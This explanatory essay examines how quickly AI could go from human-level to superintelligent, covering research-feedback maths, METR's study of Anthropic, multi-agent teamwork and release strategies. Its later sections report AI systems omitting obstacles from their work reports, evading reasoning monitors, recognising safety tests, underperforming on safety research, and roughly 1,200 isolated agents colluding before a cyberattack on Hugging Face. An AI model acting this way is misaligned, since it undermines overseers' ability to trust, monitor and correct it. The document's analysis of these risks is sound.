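Suppose that hardware is fixed and that AI does all the research. If S is software efficiency and R is cumulative research, then S grows in proportion to R^r. To double S, the AI researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the last doubling also made the AI workforce twice as productive. Each doubling therefore takes

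2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter. If r is below 1, they get longer, because new ideas become harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient, which is about the same as the thousandfold increase Genewein and colleagues used in one of their calculations of the time from AGI to ASI.

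| r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 months | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1 year | 2.4 years | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 8 years | 256 years | 511 years |

Small differences in r greatly change the timeline. Ten doublings take about three years at r = 1.2 and twelve years at r = 0.8. The starting speed also matters. If full automation cut the first doubling to one month, every time in the table would shrink to a sixth. Ten doublings would then take ten months at r = 1, even though progress would not be accelerating.

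At r = 2, the formula allows infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months. That is impossible, since there must be some limit to what a given set of chips can do. As the software approached that limit, r would fall. The route to superintelligence depends mainly on how many doublings there would be before r fell.

The formula also covers only the thinking and coding in research. It leaves out experiments, which use the same fixed hardware. Suppose that doubling the AI workforce raises research output by only 41% (a factor of 2^0.5), because the extra researchers have to wait for computing time. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 0.5) times as long as the last. At r = 2, progress no longer accelerates, and ten doublings take five years instead of 20 months. At r = 1, they take 37 years instead of five. These figures probably overstate the delay, because more efficient software also reduces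 the computing time that many experiments need.

### Estimates of r

Researchers have tried to estimate r from the history of software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho did so for several fields in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records. Their estimates for some other kinds of software were above 1, with wide margins of error. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), with a central value of 1.2. They gave full automation about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one.

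A range that wide includes both the 20 months and the 511 years in the table. More historical data might not narrow it much, because AI companies hired researchers and bought computers at the same time, making it hard to tell which produced the progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu ran into this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which used data from four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, extra researchers could easily make up for a shortage of computing power, but in another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they could hardly make up for it at all.

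### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that any such acceleration would last. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, that one slow step can hold back a whole process, and that improvements eventually run into physical limits. He adds that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the things that produce it, as chess programs' ratings did while hardware improved exponentially.

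Good evidence supports his point about ideas, but it does not show that r is below 1. The best-known example comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. By the 2010s, keeping up the regular doubling in the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research effort had doubled just over four times while chip density doubled about 20 times, so r for chips was around 5. Ideas were getting harder to find the whole time, but progress would still have sped up if chips could have designed their own successors. Software may be different, as the figure for Stockfish suggests.

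Slow growth in intelligence changes the value of r needed for acceleration. If each doubling of efficiency adds the same amount to an AI's ability, then r = 1 produces steady progress, and ability accelerates only if r is above 1. Thorstad's arguments are more convincing against a sustained acceleration than against a short one, and ten doublings might be enough to get from AGI to ASI.

### METR's study of Anthropic

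The best evidence that the loop has started comes from inside Anthropic. METR studied the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and the test scores of unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. It published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, shows the rate rising from about 15 points a year to about 29. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024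 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The result depends a lot on the choice of data and method, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One explanation for the gap is that Anthropic's older models scored lower than they should have, which would make the recent rise look steeper. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it covers newer, unreleased models.

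METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably contributed a lot when it began in late 2025. AI contributed mostly by helping people. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR's view is that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

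If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, the same figure Lifland and colleagues take from the study. They stress that this is much more impressive than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In the ten-week project, making the seven weeks of human work 1.7 times as fast would make the whole project only 1.4 times as fast, because the experiments would still take just as long. To make the whole project 1.7 times as fast, AI would have to make the human work 2.4 times as fast.

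Employees' estimates are far higher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their productivity with the best internal model at about 12 times what it would be without AI, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, with good reason. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. Those tools were much worse than today's, but the trial showed how badly people can misjudge their own speed. In a later survey by METR (2026), participants typically said that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group.

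Taken literally, the claim that AI made Anthropic's employees four times as productive is a strong one. It means that AI assistance is as useful to the company as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, in meetings as well as in coding. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research thought this very unlikely in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

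Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR writes that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes the evidence that compute was not the cause. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That defence is reasonable, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgment for the most important part of the argument.

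METR also concluded that Anthropic had been too cautious in estimating how much AI had sped up its research. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August the company did not yet believe AI had made its research twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier risk report for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

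### Other explanations for the speed-up

Something other than AI research assistants could have raised the scores. Claude Mythos Preview did unusually well in early 2026, and Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the result might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have caught up after lagging behind other companies. He also thought Mythos might have used an exceptional amount of computing power, since it cost about five times as much to use as earlier models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* added that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily to its own internal tests.

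METR had data on several models that came after Mythos Preview, so a fluke is less likely than if the evidence were a single good model. The possibility that Anthropic was catching up is harder to dismiss, because METR lists an unusually slow period between 2023 and 2025 as a reason it might have overestimated the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI.

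The index could also overstate or understate AI progress. It consists mostly of tasks that a computer can score, which suit reinforcement learning, so a model could improve faster on the index than at running a research project. But METR found signs that the index has sometimes understated how much new models change people's work.

The runaway loop in the formula requires each gain in research speed to help bring about the next, so a one-off doubling of speed is not enough, even if AI did cause most of the acceleration. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in ideas, data or computing power that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more information.

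### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, makes the best empirical case against expecting the loop to run by itself soon. He used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work to estimate how long a research task AI could complete reliably. At an 80% success rate, AI at Google could handle tasks that would take a person about nine minutes, and AI at OpenAI could handle tasks that would take about 16 minutes. The OpenAI figure is higher than the one OpenAI reported because Naam allowed for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faulty tools.

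Benchmarks suggest that AI can complete much longer tasks than it does in real work. As a rule of thumb, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time on METR's tests has doubled with every five-point gain on the Epoch index. Naam calculates that estimates of this kind are 33 times too high for OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times too high for Google's. The estimate in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

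Part of the gap is that METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project can sometimes do the same task in a tenth of the time. That difference would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Test designers also prefer tasks with clear instructions and an obvious right answer, which AI handles best.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so AI could make up for it in less than two years if task lengths doubled every four months. But Naam finds that real task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, the gap will widen. However, five months of data from one company is limited evidence, and he has no comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

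Naam and METR could both be right. Suppose a researcher gives an AI forty 15-minute tasks in a day and it completes 32 correctly. She has saved a lot of time if she can quickly spot the other eight. Nobody could leave the same AI alone with a three-month project, because it would build on its early mistakes. AI that is reliable only on short tasks can therefore double the speed of research under human supervision and still be far from replacing the researchers. Naam's data count more against forecasts of a SAR in the next year than against METR's estimate of what has happened so far.

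### OpenAI's November models

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released on 17 November, rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets this threshold, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it. OpenAI's 2025 definition of "High" was roughly that a model helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would. The next level, "Critical", required a superhuman research agent or a fivefold speed-up lasting several months. Astra's rating therefore fits METR's picture of research that people direct and AI assists.

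OpenAI also reported that both models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they describe their work. A researcher who is told that a new training method works, but not that half the tests crashed, may build it into the next model. People can catch such errors by checking everything, but this is slow, and a company in a hurry has a reason to do less of it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi draws attention to another of OpenAI's findings, that GPT-6.2 Astra is better in some tests at evading the software that monitors its written reasoning.

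Google's leaders also say the loop has begun. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", as quoted in *2027*, a personal blog by therandomarchivist. Unlike METR's study, such remarks include no measurements.

### How far the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward by years because of METR's study. In December 2025 it had pushed them back, mainly because its members had come to think AI would help less with research before it could do all of it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, shortened the group's timelines only slightly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was about 2030.

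On 10 November, every contributor to the new update forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

They used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive:

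| Method | Estimated arrival of a SAR |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in employees' own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

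The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they were independent. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates move later. At the bottom of METR's range, progress would be 1.3 times as fast as before, and if AI accounted for 80% of that increase, its speed-up would be only 1.24 times. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for 2026.

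The earliest date may also be unreliable. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Lifland and colleagues now keep only the rare runs in which that happened and check when a SAR appears in them. This is the right way to update the model if it is sound. But a result this unlikely under the model is also a sign that something in the model is wrong, in which case the remaining runs may be wrong about the future too. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake and reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors.

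The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also expects AI to improve much faster in 2027 than before. He puts the chance of a SAR that year somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's study, since the companies had been making similar claims for months. If nobody tries to slow down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

Under these forecasts, any human-level stage would be short. If a SAR arrives during 2027 and TED-AI has about an even chance of arriving before 2028, AI could go from automating its own research to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in less than a year. TED-AI might still not count as ASI by Google DeepMind's definition, since it need not outperform large groups of experts.

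## Superintelligence built from many copies or many specialised systems

A hospital can do things that no single doctor can. Similarly, a group of AI systems could be superintelligent even if none of its members were. The group might consist of many copies of one human-level system, or of many specialised systems that together cover every task. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by treating millions of cooperating copies as a single system. So AGI might still lead to ASI even if AI that does AI research never produced a much better individual system.

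### Copying, speed and shared learning

Training a human engineer takes about twenty years, and a country that wants twice as many engineers has to train each one separately. An AI engineer is software, so a company can copy it. If the company also copies its memory, the new engineer already knows the project. The company could start 5,000 copies for a busy week, stop them on Friday and resume them months later from the same point.

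More computing power can also let each copy think faster or follow several lines of thought at once. Today's language models already process several books in seconds.

Much of what people learn is lost when they pass it on by talking or writing. Copies of one neural network can share learning more directly. Each copy does different work, and training software calculates how that work should change the network's internal settings, then averages the changes and applies the result to every copy. This sharing is limited because a record of another copy's decisions doesn't always show why they worked. Most current models also don't change while people use them, so the sharing happens when the company trains the next version.

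These advantages grow with effective compute. Ten more years of tenfold annual growth would multiply it by ten billion. Genewein and colleagues calculate that, for each copy that can run today, there could then be more copies than there are people. Even if spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would cut the cost of a given piece of AI work by three quarters each year. A job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The real number of copies may be lower, because more advanced systems may need more computing for each task and companies may use much of the new capacity for research.

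### Six million years of work in one year

Suppose a company runs 200,000 copies of a human-level system, each at 30 times the speed of a person. If the work divides perfectly, the copies do 6 million person-years of work in a year. That is 60 times the 100,000 person-years that the group in DeepMind's test for ASI, 10,000 experts working for ten years, would do.

Work rarely divides perfectly, since people duplicate each other's efforts and wait for each other's results. Suppose instead that the value of extra workers grows only with the square root of their number, so that four times as many workers get twice as much done. Useful output is then

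speed × years × √(number of workers)

| Group | Person-years if work divides perfectly | With the square-root discount |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed, for one year | 6,000,000 | 13,400 |
| 200,000 copies at human speed, for one year | 200,000 | 450 |
| 10,000 experts, for ten years | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The copies are still ahead, but by a factor of 13 instead of 60. Their lead comes from their speed, which the discount doesn't affect because a worker who thinks faster has no extra colleagues to coordinate with. The 200,000 copies would do less than half as much as the experts if they worked at human speed, while about 1,100 copies working at 30 times human speed would match the experts.

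The calculation leaves out time spent waiting for experiments, which faster thinking can't shorten. It also treats each copy as the equal of an expert, although an AGI only has to match the median person. With a 13-fold lead, the copies would still match the experts if one expert were worth 13 of them. But the weakest part of the argument is its assumption that enough ordinary work adds up to expert work.

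### Whether more minds can replace a better one

Copying a system doesn't make it any cleverer, so a company with 200,000 median minds may never be able to do what one exceptional mind can. For example, a thousand people who can't understand general relativity wouldn't have discovered it by working together.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on the problem. Suppose the solution requires one unusual idea, and each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it. If 200,000 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^200,000, or about 86%. If no mind of that kind could find the idea, the group's chance is zero however many copies try.

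Copies start with the same knowledge and habits, so their attempts at a problem aren't independent. They tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, which would also be dangerous if they ran a power grid. If 200,000 attempts were only as varied as 1,000 independent ones, the chance of success would drop from 86% to 1%. The group also has to recognise the right answer when one copy finds it, which is hard for a problem like designing a pension system.

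Training can overcome part of the problem. If an AI could keep learning on the job, one copy running at 30 times human speed could get through twenty years' study of chemistry in eight months, at least for the parts that need no laboratory, and the company could then copy the trained AI. But most people wouldn't become Einstein however long they studied, and the same may be true of a median AI.

Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic about groups, which they think could go far beyond AGI even if individual systems stay near human level. They acknowledge that individual systems could be held there because AI trained mainly on human concepts may struggle to form new ones. But they find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would not amount to ASI. They leave open whether a group of nearly identical language models can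 gain as much from working together as people with different skills do.

The case for copies is strongest when a job divides into many parts and somebody can check the results, as in testing software or auditing accounts. But an ASI would also have to solve problems where one rare insight matters more than any amount of labour, and the case is weakest there.

### How soon ASI could follow AGI

If copies are enough, the time between AGI and ASI could be very short. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that had just trained the first human-level system would probably already have the hardware to run many copies. The human-level stage might then last only as long as it took to organise them. AISafety.info, an educational project on AI risk, argues that an economy whose workers can be copied and sped up would run faster than ours and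 might grow explosively. It expects even a gradual transition to take years rather than centuries.

The running cost could delay this. Suppose the first human-level system reaches that level only by thinking at great length, at a cost of $1,000 an hour. Running 200,000 copies all year would cost about $1.75 trillion, which no company could afford. If the cost fell each year to a quarter of the previous year's, the bill would be about $7 billion after four years. AGI would then exist for several years before anyone could afford to run that many copies.

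Individual systems could stay at human level long after the group had become superintelligent. An accountant might work beside an AI no better at the job than she is, while 200,000 copies of it together outperform an entire research field. Whether AI was still at human level would depend on whether one judged the copy in her office or the whole group.

### What happens when AI agents work in teams

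The square-root discount is only an assumption. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI agents gain or lose by working in teams. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. With the same computing budget, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents.

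Results varied widely around that average, depending on the task. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63.1%, which was 80.8% higher than a single agent's 34.9%. One agent could study news and regulation while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In a planning game where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did at least 39% worse than a single agent, and teams whose agents worked separately did 70% worse.

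To make a wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, and messages between the agents used up computing they needed for thinking.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to make results worse once a single agent could succeed more than 45% of the time, because there was less left to gain and coordination still added overhead. This is a loose pattern, since their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it. Teams also multiplied errors, about 17-fold when agents worked without checking one another and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work.

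These experiments show that the loss from dividing work among agents depends on the task. The loss is small for some work, but for other work a second agent does harm. The experiments do not show that 200,000 copies would be useless, because the teams had at most four agents and each extra agent left less computing power for the others. A company that adds copies would normally add computing power as well.

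Two agents working together can do worse than one working alone. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same software, and the two could send each other messages. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that had to add both features. Messages helped the agents avoid conflicting edits but didn't raise their success rate. Agents left direct questions unanswered, broke promises about what they would change, and were wrong about what their partner was doing.

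Khatua and colleagues made the tasks a hard test of teamwork by choosing features that affected the same parts of the code, and the models they tested date from 2025. In a few cases, agents successfully divided up the work or negotiated a solution, so developers may be able to train this skill by rewarding it.

Larger teams are harder to coordinate, a problem familiar to human managers. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, the software engineer Fred Brooks warned that extra programmers can slow a project down. A team of n workers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, which is 28 pairs for 8 workers, 496 for 32 and about 20 billion for 200,000. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications and measured how much text the model processed per agent. The amount was lowest with about eight agents and rose in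 larger teams.

Eight may not be the best team size, though, because the measure leaves out the quality of the work and the time it took. Total use also kept rising with every agent added, so a single agent used the least. Wu and colleagues also tried a team in which most messages went through a coordinator, which limits the number of connections. The team's work was about as good as that of other systems with similar total use, but it took longer. Genewein and colleagues think AI organisations could eventually avoid much of this delay because an AI manager could talk directly to every worker, without layers of middle managers, but nobody has tested this with anything like 200,000 agents.

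Agents have also coordinated on a large scale when nobody asked them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them later took part in the attack, according to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language summary of the findings. The incident shows that hundreds of agents can organise themselves around a shared project, which nobody would have expected from the results for pairs of programmers. It doesn't show how efficiently the agents worked or whether a few could have done the same.

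### Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

A group of AI systems might be superintelligent even if none of them is general. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that AI would develop as a growing range of services, each performing a particular kind of task. He called the result Comprehensive AI Services. One system might translate documents and another design aircraft parts. Together they would eventually cover every task at a superintelligent level, although no single system could do them all.

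A fixed collection of services would fail whenever somebody needed something new. Drexler therefore included the service of developing new services. If a city wanted software to predict floods, for example, the process might run like this:

1. One system interprets the city's request and asks about anything unclear.
2. Others suggest designs, then build and test a flood predictor.
3. The city uses the finished predictor, which has no ability to redesign itself.
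4. Monitoring systems collect its errors and the users' complaints, and the developers' systems produce an improved version.

In this model, general intelligence belongs to the whole process of development. AI also speeds up AI research, as in the loop that leads to a SAR, but the improvement comes from many research tools rather than from one agent rewriting itself. Drexler concluded that general agents would add nothing of unique value, and that superintelligent services would probably exist before anyone built such an agent. AI would then skip AGI in an unusual sense, because no individual system would have passed through human-level generality. The collection as a whole would still meet the definition of AGI on its way to ASI.

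He also thought this would be safer. A translation system may need a lot of knowledge about law, chemistry and human psychology, but its job ends once the document is translated, so it doesn't need to make long-term plans. In the slides for a January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". It was a forecast and also a recommendation, which could be good advice even if the forecast was wrong.

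### Why general agents might win anyway

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after months of conversations with Drexler, described his ideas as important but raised doubts about many of his conclusions. One reason for doubt is that training many separate systems could cost more than adapting one general model. Suppose a company wants AI for 1,000 tasks, and training a separate system for each costs $10 million, or $10 billion in all. If $9 million of each system's training goes on the same knowledge of language and the world, the company could train one general model on that knowledge for $9 million and spend $1 million adapting it to each task, for a total of about $1 billion. Drexler's own example of a translator that understands law, chemistry and psychology supports this argument, because such a translator already has much of the knowledge that a general system needs.

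General agents also avoid handovers. A single agent can use everything it has encountered so far, whereas a specialist has only what the others have passed on. Kim and colleagues identify this as one of the drawbacks of teams. It matters most for long jobs whose steps depend on one another, such as running a building project.

Some customers will also want an agent because it can act without detailed instructions. A business owner may prefer to tell one system to increase profits and let it decide how, rather than order market research, advertising and accounting from separate services. Drexler argued that services could do all the same productive work as a general agent. Even if they could, the owner would still have to decide which work to order, while a competitor with a general agent wouldn't.

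The general models of 2026 count against the forecast that capable AI would consist mainly of specialised systems. GPT-6 Astra, a single model, scored highly on both research mathematics and puzzles with unknown rules. Genewein and colleagues observe that when developers build teams of specialists, the "specialists" are often the same general model with different instructions, and much of the benefit comes from working in parallel. In many cases specialisation starts from a general system, the reverse of the order that Drexler expected.

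Other parts of his model have held up better. AI companies develop new models in a separate process from the one that serves customers, and AI speeds up that process mainly as a tool for researchers. General models also call on narrower programs to do calculations or run code. Four years later, Drexler thought his abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though language models were very different from anything he had anticipated.

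The Hugging Face incident is a problem for Drexler's safety argument. He thought collusion between AI systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt under the right conditions, but the agents in that incident were supposed to be isolated and found a way to communicate anyway. They all came from one company, so the incident is weaker evidence about services with different designs and owners. But if most services are versions of a few general models, together they will look more like the 1,200 agents than like the diverse system he described.

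## Going in steps or aiming straight at superintelligence

AI companies can choose how much of their progress toward superintelligence the public sees. A company can release each stronger system as it finishes it, so that people use roughly human-level AI before anything far beyond it exists. Or it can release nothing until it has a superintelligence, which people in the industry call a straight shot. A company on a straight shot would probably still build human-level systems, because it needs something to test its methods on, but outsiders would not get to use those systems and find their flaws.

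### What the companies plan

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build superintelligence directly. On its website, the company promised "one goal and one product" and said it planned to advance AI's abilities as fast as possible while keeping its safety work ahead of them.

Sutskever was less sure of the plan by November 2025. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the company still intended a straight shot, he answered "Maybe." He still liked being outside what he called the rat race, where competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he had come to think that people need to see powerful AI working because they can't grasp it from essays. He also thought superintelligence might take so long that the company would have to change its plan.

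Sutskever added that even a straight shot would involve a gradual release. He compares superintelligence to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor, partly by trial and error at work. Learning on the job would be its strongest skill at the start and factual knowledge its weakest, the reverse of the six-skill example. It would not meet Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI on its first day, but it might soon afterward because, as Patel pointed out, copies could learn every job in the economy at once and pool what they had learned. Any human-level stage would then come after the release, and it could be short.

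Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, still described it on its web page as a straight-shot laboratory in August 2026. That is weak evidence of what the company would do now, especially after its founder said "maybe".

OpenAI has long argued for going in steps. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that releasing weaker systems first would help avoid having only one chance to get things right, and would give people and governments time to adapt. He also thought a slow transition was more likely if it began soon, before the world had many spare computers that a new method could use. In 2025 the company said it had once pictured AGI as a single moment, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

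Microsoft has proposed aiming for superhuman ability in chosen fields. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who led the company's AI division, called for systems that solve particular problems, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, and have limited freedom to act on their own. In a Microsoft test that year, the company's diagnostic system solved 85.5% of a set of difficult published cases. Doctors, who had to work without colleagues or reference books, solved about 20%.

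Microsoft's medical product is narrow, but it runs on a general language model. The system has the model act as a panel of doctors, and it got its best result with OpenAI's o3, which could also write software. If superhuman medicine depends on a general model, somebody still has to build that model and decide how to release it. Microsoft's approach usefully limits what each product may do, but developers still have to choose between going in steps and aiming straight at superintelligence.

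### What people could learn from a human-level stage

Patel gave Sutskever the usual argument for going in steps. Aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became reliable mainly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and less because engineers thought hard about safety beforehand. He saw no reason why AGI should be different.

Widespread use reveals rare faults that testing misses. If an AI makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 10,000 jobs, a company that runs 5,000 test jobs has only a 39% chance of seeing it. If customers give the released system a million jobs a day, they will see the mistake about 100 times a day. When the AI is at human level, a person can often recognise the mistake and repair the damage.

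The Hugging Face attack shows the value of seeing a fault early. It caused little economic damage, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treated it as a warning about stronger systems in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

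Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, thinks humanity might find it hard to recover if the same thing happened with a model several generations ahead. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) agrees that such an incident could grow out of control but lists ways it might not. The AI might stop once it had its reward, or people might notice in time. Either way, companies learned about the problem while its consequences were still small, through an internal evaluation that went wrong. A human-level stage can therefore teach something even without a product release, provided the company tells others what happened.

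Visible AI can also change how people behave. In the 2025 interview, Sutskever predicted that as AI came to feel powerful, rival companies would cooperate on safety, and governments and the public would want to act. Events since then partly support his prediction. In July 2026, staff from several competing companies signed a joint statement, which Fortune (2026) described as a request for the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" development. The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Because institutions change slowly, practice of this kind may be as useful as any technical lesson, but it depends on people seeing the systems.

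A third benefit is that human-level AI could do safety research. In *Paul Christiano*, Christiano told Patel (2026) that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence, so the hope is that AI systems will find a solution as AI research accelerates. Amodei argues that even without such help, current models give researchers something worth studying. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models could barely act on their own and studying their motives would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria.

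AI may be better at making AI stronger than at making it safe. A computer can measure whether a new training method is faster, but nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a future superintelligence will be honest. In November, thezvi briefly mentioned in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If that pattern continues, a human-level stage would speed up capabilities research more than safety research, unless companies deliberately held capabilities research back.

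### Why those lessons might not be enough

People could learn the wrong lesson from a system that can detect when they are watching. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra recognized safety tests around half the time. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

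It would hardly matter if an unsafe model recognised a random half of its tests. If it behaves well in those but misbehaves in 10% of the others, it misbehaves in 5% overall, and its chance of getting through 100 tests without misbehaving is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The danger is that it recognises exactly the tests where misbehaviour would count most, in which case more tests of the same kind would add little.

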